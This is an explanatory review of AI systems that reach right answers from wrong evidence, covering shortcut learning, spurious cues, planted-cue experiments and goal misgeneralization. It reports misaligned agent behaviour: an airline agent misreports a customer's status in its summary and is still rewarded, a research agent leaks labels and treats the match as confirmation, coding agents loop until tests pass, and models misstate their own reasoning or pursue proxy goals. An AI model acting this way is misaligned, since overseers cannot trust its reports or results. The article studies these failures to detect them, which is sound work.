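# Right answers from wrong evidence as a predictor of failure when conditions change

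## What it means to be right on wrong evidence

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, showed him around Germany in the early 1900s, and Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof. His answers were mostly right, but he got them by watching the questioner's body. Researchers in artificial intelligence now use the horse's name for a similar problem. A system can give a right answer while relying on the wrong part of an image, an invalid derivation or a faulty procedure, and it may keep scoring well as long as its inputs stay the same. It is still an open question whether bad evidence, spotted early, predicts that the system will fail when the inputs change.

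A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. In *Clever Hans*, published in German in 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst compared how the horse did when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present knew it. When Hans had to tap out a number printed on a card, he was right 98% of the time if the questioner knew the number and 8% if nobody did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the two men repeated them knowing the answers.

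Tests with large blinders narrowed down the explanation further. Hans was right in 89% of tests when he could see the questioner and in 6% when he could not. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, then unknowingly gave a tiny cue by jerking their heads up at the correct tap. Once Pfungst had identified this cue, he could give it on purpose and predict which wrong answer Hans would give. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

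### Right answers, sound grounding

Grounding is the relation between an answer and the evidence that should support it. An answer can be right or wrong, and its grounding can be sound or flawed. All four combinations can occur with the same problem, such as 3 plus 4.

| | Sound grounding | Flawed grounding |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | A pupil adds the two numbers and says 7 | Hans taps 7 because the questioner's head jerks up at 7 |
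| **Wrong answer** | A pupil adds the right numbers, slips and says 8 | Hans taps 14 because the questioner's head stays down until 14 |

Hans's 7 is a flawed success, meaning a correct answer or passed task reached through wrong evidence, invalid reasoning or a faulty procedure. An accuracy score counts it the same as the pupil's 7. Researchers also use the terms "false positives", "lucky passes" and "corrupt successes". In *The Case for Model Science*, Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) use the phrase "right for the wrong reason" and criticise benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, for measuring whether a model performs but not why.

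Sound grounding does not guarantee a right answer either. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 100 failures of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. In about 15% of them, the model's attention (the weights that set how much each part of the image contributes) was concentrated on the relevant object. The model could attend only to the chair and still answer "no" when asked if there was a chair. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found the same problem in several models and improved their answers by highlighting the evidence that their deeper layers had already picked out.

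Cases are also easy to misclassify. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, about 22% of correct answers came with scattered attention, which looks like flawed grounding. But these were overwhelmingly answers to questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy, which can be answered from the general texture of the picture.

### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on, or passed its tests on, and the data it receives later. If a system was trained only on photographs of cows in fields, photographs of cows on a beach are a shift. In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on data like the training data, such as new photographs of cows in fields. Out-of-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on data that differ in a stated way, such as the beach photographs. The difference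 must be stated because a model may handle a new background and still fail on blurred photographs.

A spurious cue is a feature that occurs with the right answer in the available data but does not make it right. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) recounts a case that Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found in 2019, in which an image classifier with good scores recognised horses by a watermark on the photographs. A watermark has nothing to do with horses, but grass, another spurious cue, is some evidence of a cow. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) concentrates on correlations that may well be relevant but are not generally reliable.

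Shortcut learning means learning a rule that works on the available data but relies on a spurious cue instead of the intended evidence. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, compare it to Bob, a student who learns a chapter by rote the night before a multiple-choice exam and appears to do better than Alice, who tried to understand it. They also trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes moved to other corners. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, location, number of white pixels), and no test drawn from the same source can distinguish them.

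The usual definition of a shortcut, given by Geirhos and colleagues, is a rule that does well on data like the training data and fails on data that differ. Every shortcut therefore predicts failure by definition. To find out whether right answers from wrong evidence predict failure, one has to identify the flaw from the evidence the system uses, independently of whether it later fails. Failure may not follow, for instance if the wrong evidence still goes with the right answer after conditions change.

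### Three kinds of task

Suppose someone with poor sight photographs a tin and asks what is in it. A model might answer "tomato soup" because it read the label or because it guessed from the red colour. *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People* (Azim and Achour, 2026) tested open-source models on photographs taken by visually impaired people. The models gave correct answers but struggled to link them to the right region of the image. This finding is provisional because it depends on a segmentation tool (software that divides the image into regions), and the researchers name the tool's quality as a constraint.

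The classic case in mathematics is cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, which is correct even though the same method wrongly reduces 26/64 to 1/2. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this fraction to illustrate one of six types of unsound solution found in a small language model's work. In a longer example, the model had to find all pairs of functions satisfying an equation. After trying two pairs that led to contradictions, it wrote down the correct pair without deriving it, checked it for n = 1, and declared it the only solution. Some flaws on the list are less serious. Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero, for example, is sloppy but harmless in a problem where x is 2.

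Agents, models that carry out tasks through tools, can go wrong in more ways. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) describe a simulated airline customer who falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", then passed her to a human colleague, describing her in its summary as a Gold member. The agent received full marks because the test checked only that it had opened the profile and left the database unchanged.

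*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a subtler case. A research agent generated artificial signals from a separate template for each class, added noise, and then "cleaned" the signals by fitting the same template formula to them. This almost gave the classifier the class label. Accuracy rose by 28.8 percentage points, exactly the gain in the published paper the agent was reproducing, and the agent treated the match as confirmation.

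"Faulty procedure" is a broader category than "wrong evidence". *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two coding agents that fix the same bug. One finds the root cause, makes a small change and verifies it, while the other loops through failed checks until some patch passes the tests. The second patch may be good, but the same way of working might not succeed on a larger codebase or where a mistake cannot be undone.

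### Stated and used evidence

Stated evidence is the evidence given in a system's explanation of its answer. Used evidence is the evidence that, when altered, changes the answer. An explanation can include evidence that didn't affect the answer or omit evidence that did.

A model can get the right answer by a sound method and then describe that method incorrectly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces the internal computation by which the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, it instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

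The reverse case, where a model's explanation leaves out what changed its answer, is more worrying. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) on multiple-choice questions with planted hints, such as a suggested answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model.

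*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also notes that a chain can mention a hint that had no influence, for example when the model compares its finished answer with the suggestion. Searching the text for the hint is therefore only a rough test of faithfulness.

A mistake in a model's written reasoning does not always change its answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly, corrupted one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue from there. The final answer was wrong only 3.9% of the time on grade-school arithmetic, but 40.9% of the time on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Jia and Mu attribute the gap mainly to difficulty, so the written steps seem to matter more when the model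 finds the task hard.

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored 10,734 reasoning traces from three small models and judged the reasoning flawed in 50% to 69% of correct answers. These figures describe the evidence the models stated, and some of the answers probably never depended on the flawed part of the trace.

There are several ways to check grounding, each with its own errors. One is to alter the evidence and see whether the answer changes, as Pfungst did with the blinders. This is the most direct test of which evidence was used. Another is to verify the stated steps. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, using software that splits each written step into claims and looks for each claim in the video. If a step mentions a red chair and a blue table but the video shows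 only the chair, the step scores 0.5. The average over all steps is the model's Step Grounding Rate.

An investigator can inspect an agent's procedure through its trajectory, the record of its actions, observations and messages. When a customer asks to move a flight, Cao and colleagues would have the auditor check whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity before opening the booking, quoted the fee in the airline's policy, got a yes before making the change, and then reported the change accurately.

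### What the warning could mean

The claim that right answers from wrong evidence predict later failure can mean three different things, and support for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

The claim can be that a system which used a cue to answer a particular question correctly will get it wrong once someone changes the question so that the cue no longer points to the answer. Hans is a good example. But if a researcher learns that an answer rests on a cue only by removing the cue and seeing the answer break, the diagnosis and the failure are the same observation, so the researcher has predicted nothing. Pfungst avoided this problem because he spotted the head jerk by watching questioners before he used it to make Hans answer 14.

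The claim can also be that, of two models with similar scores, the one with more flawed successes will lose more accuracy when conditions change. Rahman and colleagues compared eight models on three kinds of task and found a correlation of 0.83 between Step Grounding Rate and how well accuracy held up out of distribution. Stronger models might do better on both, so the correlation of 0.78 among five models of about the same size is better evidence. Step Grounding Rate also covers a model's reasoning in general, not just the reasoning behind its right answers, so it measures flawed successes only indirectly.

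The claim can also be that a model which learns from flawed successes will later fail because of them. An outcome reward, a training signal that scores only the final answer, gives the same score to an answer recalled from memory as to one properly derived. Mang and colleagues argue that this reinforces the shortcut, and they propose a process reward, which also scores the steps. Sahoo and colleagues see a similar problem in collections of coding-agent trajectories, whose builders commonly keep every run that passed the tests, however it got there. These are reasons to expect harm, but confirming it requires testing the trained model under changed conditions.

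One of these claims can be true while another is false. If every model relies on the same watermark, they may all fail when it disappears, but counting flawed successes will do little to rank them. Even when the count is high, testing any of the claims requires changing the inputs and measuring accuracy again.

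## When wrong evidence should predict failure, in theory

Some simple arithmetic shows when right answers from wrong evidence ought to predict failure. The model here is only an illustration. Suppose a system answers a share c of its inputs by relying on a spurious cue, which gives the right answer with probability q. It answers the rest from sound evidence, with accuracy a. Its overall accuracy is:

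(1 − c)a + cq

Conditions then change so that the cue is right with probability q′ instead of q, and nothing else changes. Accuracy becomes (1 − c)a + cq′, so the loss is:

c(q − q′)

Suppose two models both score 88%, and a cue gives the right answer 95% of the time. Model A relies on the cue for 30% of inputs and Model B for 10%, and both use sound evidence for the rest. Model A must then be right on 85% of the inputs where it uses sound evidence, and Model B on about 87%.

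| | Model A (c = 0.3) | Model B (c = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the change | 88% | 88% |
| Flawed successes per 100 right answers | about 32 | about 11 |
| Loss if the cue becomes right only half the time | 13.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Loss if the cue holds | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who could recognise flawed successes would correctly pick A as the model with more to lose, but would not know whether A will lose anything, because that depends on whether the cue stops predicting the right answer. Hans, for example, had a c close to 1, but he kept answering correctly as long as his questioners knew the answers.

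Real changes rarely affect only the cue. If accuracy on sound evidence also falls, from a to a′, the loss is (1 − c)(a − a′) + c(q − q′). For example, fog might hide the cows in a set of photographs but not the grass. If a falls by 10 points for both models and q stays the same, A loses 7 points and B loses 9. A has more flawed successes but loses less accuracy, so an audit would rank the two models in the wrong order for this change.

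### Reasoning shortcuts

A cue can lead to the right answer every time and still be the wrong evidence. Researchers have a detailed theory of this for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines a neural network with explicit logical rules. The network identifies concepts in the input, such as a red light in a photograph, and the rules derive an answer from those concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews a flaw in these systems called a reasoning shortcut, in which the system gives accurate answers that obey its rules but gets the concepts wrong.

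Their main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. In training, the network usually gets only the correct action for each photograph, because labelling every pedestrian and every light is expensive. It may therefore learn to classify pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops whenever it should, so its accuracy doesn't suffer. More photographs wouldn't correct the mistake, even if they covered every combination of lights and pedestrians. But if someone puts the same network in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on in an emergency even when there are pedestrians in the road.

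The formal definition compares the concepts that are really present with the ones the network outputs. Write g for the true concepts in an input, α(g) for the concepts the network outputs, and β for the rules that turn concepts into an answer. In the simplest case, where the network always settles on one combination of concepts, α is a reasoning shortcut if:

- α(g) differs from g for at least one combination of concepts;
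- training could produce a network that behaves like α;
- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data, so the answers are right anyway.

For the car, g could be "pedestrian, no red light" and α(g) could be "red light, no pedestrian". Both lead to "stop". The ambulance has a different β, and under its rules the two sides of the equation no longer match.

Researchers can also use the definition to count shortcuts. Suppose a network has to decide whether two binary digits differ. The pairs 00 and 11 both give "same", and 01 and 10 both give "different". The network could read each of the four pairs as either of the two pairs that give the same answer, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible maps. One is correct and the other 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each digit separately and in the same way, the only shortcut left is to swap every 0 and 1. Labelling a single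 digit would rule that out too.

Marconato and colleagues also give conditions under which no shortcut can survive:

- The true concepts contain everything in the input that matters for the answer.
- Each input shows its concepts unambiguously.
- Each combination of concepts leads to exactly one answer.
- The system becomes less confident in its answer if the network hedges between combinations that lead to different answers.
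- The count of shortcuts, worked out as for the binary digits, is zero.

When all of these hold and training data is unlimited, any network that fits the training answers as well as possible must have learned the right concepts. Developers can lower the count by changing the rules, the range of the training data, the kind of network or the loss function (the score that training tries to improve). For example, also training the car on the ambulance's rule would expose a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights.

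The theorem requires a fixed list of concepts and known rules, which most AI systems don't have. But the underlying problem is more general and also affected the network that told stars from moons by their location. Marconato and colleagues say that shortcuts don't matter to someone who only needs accurate answers on the original task, and that it is hard to tell how common shortcuts are in real applications.

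### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that models which do better on data like their training data usually do better on shifted data too. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted accuracy on one kind of data against accuracy on the other. On a scale that stretches out the values near 0% and 100%, the points usually fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested on a newly collected version of its test set. It accounted for 98.4% among 162 models that classified satellite images and were tested on images from later years. If harmful cues were common, one might instead expect the models that exploit them most to do well on ordinary tests and badly after a shift.

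Researchers have often concluded from this pattern that it is rare for a cue to help in distribution and hurt out of it, as Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. If so, auditing right answers for flawed evidence would add little, because a developer could pick the model with the best ordinary score.

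However, accuracy on the line describes the order of the models, and the models that Miller and colleagues tested could lose a lot of accuracy and still stay in order. The illustrative formula shows how this could happen even if every model relied on a harmful cue. Suppose they all use the cue for 30% of inputs and differ only in how well they use sound evidence. When q falls from 0.95 to 0.5, a model with a = 0.85 drops from 88% to 74.5%, and a model with a = 0.95 drops from 95% to 81.5%. Both lose 13.5 points, so their order doesn't change.

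The models' ranking can reverse after the change if they differ mainly in how much they use the cue. With a held at 0.85 for both, a model with c = 0.1 scores 86% before the change and 81.5% after it, while a model with c = 0.3 scores 88% before and 74.5% after. This reversal requires the cue to be more reliable than the sound evidence before the change and less reliable afterwards.

Miller and colleagues found some exceptions themselves. One was in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue samples in which models look for tumours. Models that scored 95% at the hospitals they had trained on scored anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at a new hospital. Teney, Lin and colleagues studied the same data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. (ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution.) They retrained the last layer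 of each of ten networks many times, varying the random starting point and the number of passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that did better at the familiar hospitals tended to do worse at the new one.

This pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes through the data. They argue that earlier studies missed reversals by sampling too narrow a range of models. They also found reversals in four of five other datasets.

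### Reversals hidden in the average

Salaudeen and colleagues looked for subsets of shifted test sets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to do worse, even though such models tend to do better on the full test set. Their method, OODSelect, starts with 710 to 4,200 models per task, all trained on the same data. The researchers record which models get each example in the shifted test set right. They then choose a subset size and adjust the selection of examples step by step to make the correlation between accuracy on the subset and in-distribution accuracy as negative as possible. They use 60% of the models for this search, another 20% to choose among the results, and the last 20% for the final test.

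The relation counted as reversed if the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The largest subsets that met this standard varied a lot in size.

| Task | Size of shifted test set | Largest subset where the relation reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: is anything abnormal? | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments: toxic or not? | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5: is there a tumour? | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
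| Objects in photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4: is there a tumour? | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Wild animals in camera-trap photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

In the most striking case, chest X-rays, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is −0.83 in a subset of 50,000 images, which is most of the test set. The trend in the remaining images is strong enough to raise the correlation across the whole set to 0.85, which looks like accuracy on the line.

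There is good evidence that a subset like this is not just a product of searching through so many images. The reversal also appears in models that the search never used, and for the chest X-rays, this holds even when those models have entirely different architectures. Random subsets of the same size keep the positive correlation. The images that most models get wrong usually show a correlation near zero or a much weaker reversal, so the subsets are not just the hardest images.

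The result for hospital 5 is less certain. Salaudeen and colleagues also calculated rank correlations, which are less sensitive to a few unusual models. In the subset of 60,000 images, the ordinary correlation is −0.62 but the rank correlation is 0.28, so a few outliers may have caused the reversal. The researchers found no reversals when they tested vision-language models, which handle both images and text, without further training. This is hard to interpret because these models' earlier training may have included all of the data or none of it.

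OODSelect is a good reply to the claim that harmful cues must be rare, but not direct evidence that flawed successes predict failure. The search doesn't identify the cue. In one chest X-ray subset, 68% of the patients were labeled with certain conditions of the lung lining, compared with 61% in the full test set, but that difference doesn't establish what the models relied on. The researchers also didn't inspect the evidence behind the models' right answers before the shift, and they needed correct labels for the shifted data, which a developer who wants a warning before release usually won't have.

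### Shifts that leave the cue in place

Shifted test data can also contain the same cue as the training data. Salaudeen and colleagues give the link between occupation and gender as an example. If the link holds in both datasets, a model that relies on it will seem robust to the shift but still fail people who don't fit the pattern.

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in question-answering models, which find the answer to a question in a passage of text. All the models had trained on a popular dataset called SQuAD. The researchers took five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer because it is close to the question's words in the passage. For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's test questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, and measured how much accuracy fell from the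 first group to the second. They used these drops to rank the models by how little they relied on shortcuts.

They then compared this ranking with the models' rankings on five other datasets that earlier studies had used as out-of-distribution tests. A score of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The agreement was 0.81 for TriviaQA, but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. The ordinary SQuAD test, with no shift, scored 0.70. So a shifted test can be much worse at detecting reliance on shortcuts than the test it is supposed to improve on. A developer who picked the top model on some of the shifted datasets could end up with 23% more reliance on shortcuts.

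Štefánik and colleagues also trained a new model on each of the other datasets to see whether the same shortcuts worked there. The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA lost about 15% and 16% of their accuracy when the shortcuts stopped working, compared with about 3% for the model trained on SQuAD. The shortcuts are evidently useful in TriviaQA and SearchQA too. But this only partly explains why some datasets are bad for ranking models, because TriviaQA has many shortcuts and was still the best for ranking them. The researchers suspect that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are bad for ranking models because their passages have an unusual format.

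The 0.70 for the ordinary test gives some support to accuracy on the line, since it means that more accurate models generally relied less on these shortcuts. But the study covers only five shortcuts, and models could be relying on others that nobody has documented.

A cue that survives a shift may also do no harm. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and the set is meant to include the right answer a chosen share of the time, in this case 90%. Lee trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on records from before February 2020 and tested them on records from after July 2020. Coverage, the share of sets that include the right answer, fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points.

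Before using the test data, Lee measured how much each model depended on its most important feature, as a share of total feature importance. Models that depended more on one feature generally lost more coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for the eight tasks and 0.85 when Lee added eight tasks from other fields. In two of the worst cases, the main feature was the sales document number. New documents have new numbers, so the values in the training and test data barely overlapped (0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1), and both models lost more than 70 points of coverage.

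The model that predicted the sales office was an exception. Its top feature had 42.6% of the total importance, above Lee's warning level of 40%, but its coverage fell by only 0.1 points. Lee attributes this to the sales organisation code, whose values overlapped much more between the two periods (0.61). In the formula, c was high but q hardly changed. This is a single case, and it isn't entirely clear, because Lee calls the code the model's primary feature in one place and secondary in another.

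Lee also repeated the test using only pre-pandemic data, training on 2018 and testing on late 2019. The losses were 6 to 143 times smaller, which fits the idea that dependence on one feature does little damage until something important changes. But a dominant feature isn't necessarily a spurious cue, so the study measures exposure to a change in one feature rather than flawed successes. The correlation was also much weaker for other types of model, at 0.43 for neural networks and 0.30 for random forests, which average the results of many decision trees.

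Standard statistical tests detected a shift in the data for all eight supply-chain tasks, including the sales-office task. But the test results were little help in predicting the loss of coverage, as their correlation with it was at most 0.19.

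## Experiments that plant a misleading cue and then change it

Lee could only explain after the fact why the sales-office model avoided failure, because nobody chooses which features a pandemic changes. Researchers who plant a spurious cue in the training data can control what changes. After training a model, they change only the cue, so any loss of accuracy must come from that change. They set q and q′ in the formula c(q − q′), measure the loss, and solve for c, the share of inputs on which the model relied on the cue.

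*Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) describes this precise control as the main advantage of synthetic data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that researchers have found spurious cues in many popular datasets in hindsight, but that these datasets are hard to use for testing new methods. Researchers therefore add decoys, such as a coloured patch on every image of one class.

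In most of these experiments, the only evidence that a model relied on the cue is that it fails after the cue changes, so the experiments don't test whether an auditor could have spotted the problem beforehand.

### Digits and birds on borrowed backgrounds

Hidayat (2026), in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, pasted black silhouettes of handwritten digits onto small photographs. Each digit had a separate set of 1 to 64 photographs, so a network could label every training image correctly by memorising the backgrounds and ignoring the digits. Hidayat tested the trained networks on images with the same pairing, then on images with the pairing shuffled so that, for example, photographs that had appeared behind 3s appeared behind 7s.

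LeNet, a small network, did well on the test with the original pairing however many photographs each digit had, so that test did not reveal how it would fail after the shuffle. After the shuffle, LeNet scored 37.5% with four photographs per digit, 71.3% with eight, and over 91% with 32 or more. More backgrounds are harder to memorise, which presumably made the network rely more on the digits. LeNet also scored about 94% when trained on digits without backgrounds, so the silhouettes were clear enough to recognise.

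Hidayat also counted how often the network answered with the digit previously paired with the background. With very few photographs per digit, it did so nearly every time. With eight, it did so for 26.9% of images, and 28.7% of its answers were wrong, so nearly all of its errors seem to have matched the background's earlier digit.

Reliance on the background also varied with the network's size and loss function. With eight photographs per digit, two networks about three and six times the size of LeNet scored only 13.0% and 26.6% after the shuffle. Hidayat suggests that larger networks can memorise more backgrounds, but claims this only for the one training recipe used. Training LeNet with a different loss function lowered its score by 33 points.

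In the best-known experiment of this kind, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019) pasted waterbirds and landbirds onto scenes of water or land to make a dataset called Waterbirds. Most birds in the 4,795 training images had the matching background, and only 56 images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network scored 97.3% on test images with the same mix as the training set, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

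Roder and Schweighofer (2026) repeated this experiment in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* and then removed all 240 mismatched images from the training set. They also tried a remedy that uses software to cut out the birds and paste them onto other backgrounds during training.

| Model | All test images | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, with the 240 mismatched images | 93.6% | 74.9% |
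| Standard training, without them | 68.4% | 33.4% |
| Training with swapped backgrounds, without them | 95.1% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, with no training on Waterbirds | 86.5% | 70.6% |

Only 5% of the training images were mismatched, but removing them more than halved accuracy on the worst combination. Swapping backgrounds improved accuracy even though the network learned from the same birds, which is good evidence that the background caused the failures. Roder and Schweighofer found an even larger effect with four types of vehicle in four settings. When they exchanged the settings between vehicle types, the standard network scored 37.9% and a network trained with swapping scored 95.3%.

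Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model, did fairly well when prompted to ignore the background, but its accuracy dropped significantly without that prompt. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models that match images with text. Without training on Waterbirds, both averaged 72% to 75% accuracy, but scored about 51% on the worst combination of bird and background.

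These results are harder to interpret than those of the standard networks because nobody planted a cue in the large models' original training data, so the worst combination could be difficult for some other reason. The weakness also depends on the subject. On pictures of dogs in changed settings, CLIP beat the standard network at every level of difficulty, by 92.8% to 74.9% in the hardest case. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this partly to the many dog pictures in such models' training data.

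### The coin at the end of the level

A planted cue can also mislead a system that takes actions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and still went to the end of the level.

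Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Going right and going to the coin earn the same reward on every training level, so the agent's perfect training runs don't show which goal it has learned.

The agent's score after the change can also be misleading, because a player who ignores the coin often runs into it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, found that an agent trained in this way still got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the coin had moved. A policy that chose at random among different moves to the right got it in 55.50%.

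Langosco and colleagues had planted the cue, but they didn't know exactly what the agent had learned from it. It might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, so they made the wall passable. The agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it got there, so its goal was evidently to move right. However, the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin there made no discernible difference to those values.

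The problem became much less common when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found another easy fix. If the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to find it anywhere in a level. But in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's usual corner.

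*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested shares of exceptions from 0.001% to 10% of training levels in three maze games. In a game where the cheese was usually on a dish, standard training needed exceptions in about 1% of levels to produce the right goal. It needed about 10% in a game where the cheese was usually in a corner and in one where the agent collected keys to open chests, so 2% isn't a generally safe share.

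They also proved that a few exceptions may not be enough. Suppose the reward on each level is between 0 and 1, and the wrong goal leads to worse behaviour than the right one in a share α of training levels. An agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal does as well as possible on the other levels, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. Training that accepts any agent within ε of the best can therefore accept this one if α is no larger than ε. For example, if the cheese is out of its corner in 1% of levels, ignoring it lowers the average reward by at most 0.01. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible. Whether it happens also depends on which goal is easier to learn.

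Abdel Sadek and colleagues got better results by training more on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible reward. In the corner game, every version of this method they tested worked when 1% of levels were exceptions. The strongest version, which had exact information about the best possible reward, remained robust in all three games even when exceptions made up only 0.001% of the original levels. Standard training fails at these rates because the agent hardly ever encounters the exceptions, and they barely affect the average reward.

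Two more recent papers extend the coin experiment. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from over 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 changed environments, and aims to predict an agent's behavior from its training. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) applies the idea to language models. The researchers trained the models on multiple-choice questions where the right answer was always option A. Every training example was factually correct, but the models learned to choose by position. Further training without this bias reversed the effect, though unevenly.

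### One answer in two hidden worlds

The experiments with coins and backgrounds identify bad evidence mainly through the failures it causes. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, identifies it without knowing whether the answer is right. Each task shows a language model a small table of five candidates and asks it to name the one that qualifies, if exactly one does. One value that could affect the answer is missing. The model is told that a missing value is unknown, not false, and that it must not guess. It gets one tool call, which is enough to look up the value.

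Suppose candidate A meets every condition, while candidate B meets every condition but one, and its value for that one is missing. If the missing value is "no", only A qualifies and the right answer is "A". If it is "yes", both qualify and the right answer is "not established". Bronder fills in the missing value both ways for every prompt. A model that answers "A" without checking is right in one case and wrong in the other, although it has seen the same information in both.

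Bronder's software tries every possible value for the missing entry. If different values lead to different right answers, the model needs to check the entry. If the model names a candidate without checking, the software counts the claim as unsupported. The software never uses the hidden value, so it can catch an unsupported claim as easily when the candidate is right as when it is wrong.

In the main experiment, Bronder gave 256 prompts twice to each of two models. Qwen3-32B made 33 unsupported claims in 512 responses. In one of them, it wrote in its reasoning the rule that a missing value is unknown, but then treated the value as false. Gemma 4 used the tool every time and made no unsupported claims. Bronder ran Gemma with the sampling settings used for Qwen instead of those Google recommends, which may have affected this result.

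A separate test gave Qwen 64 cases in which it needed the missing value. It made 21 unsupported claims, of which 11 were right by luck and 10 were wrong. About one in five of its 54 right answers was therefore a flawed success. Bronder's software then forced a check whenever it detected an unsupported claim. Qwen corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 lucky ones, so all 64 answers were correct.

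To test whether Qwen changed its answers just because it got another turn, Bronder took the 33 unsupported claims from the main experiment and continued each conversation in three ways. Qwen withdrew all 33 claims when the tool's reply contradicted them. It kept all 33 when the reply supported them, and also when the reply had the same length and format but contained no useful information.

The nearly even split between lucky and wrong answers is a result of the design rather than a finding about Qwen. Every unsupported claim is right in one world and wrong in the other, so a lucky answer must fail if the hidden value changes. Bronder did measure how often the models skipped the check and what happened when they got the evidence. These results come from two models on small synthetic tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often deployed systems make unsupported claims.

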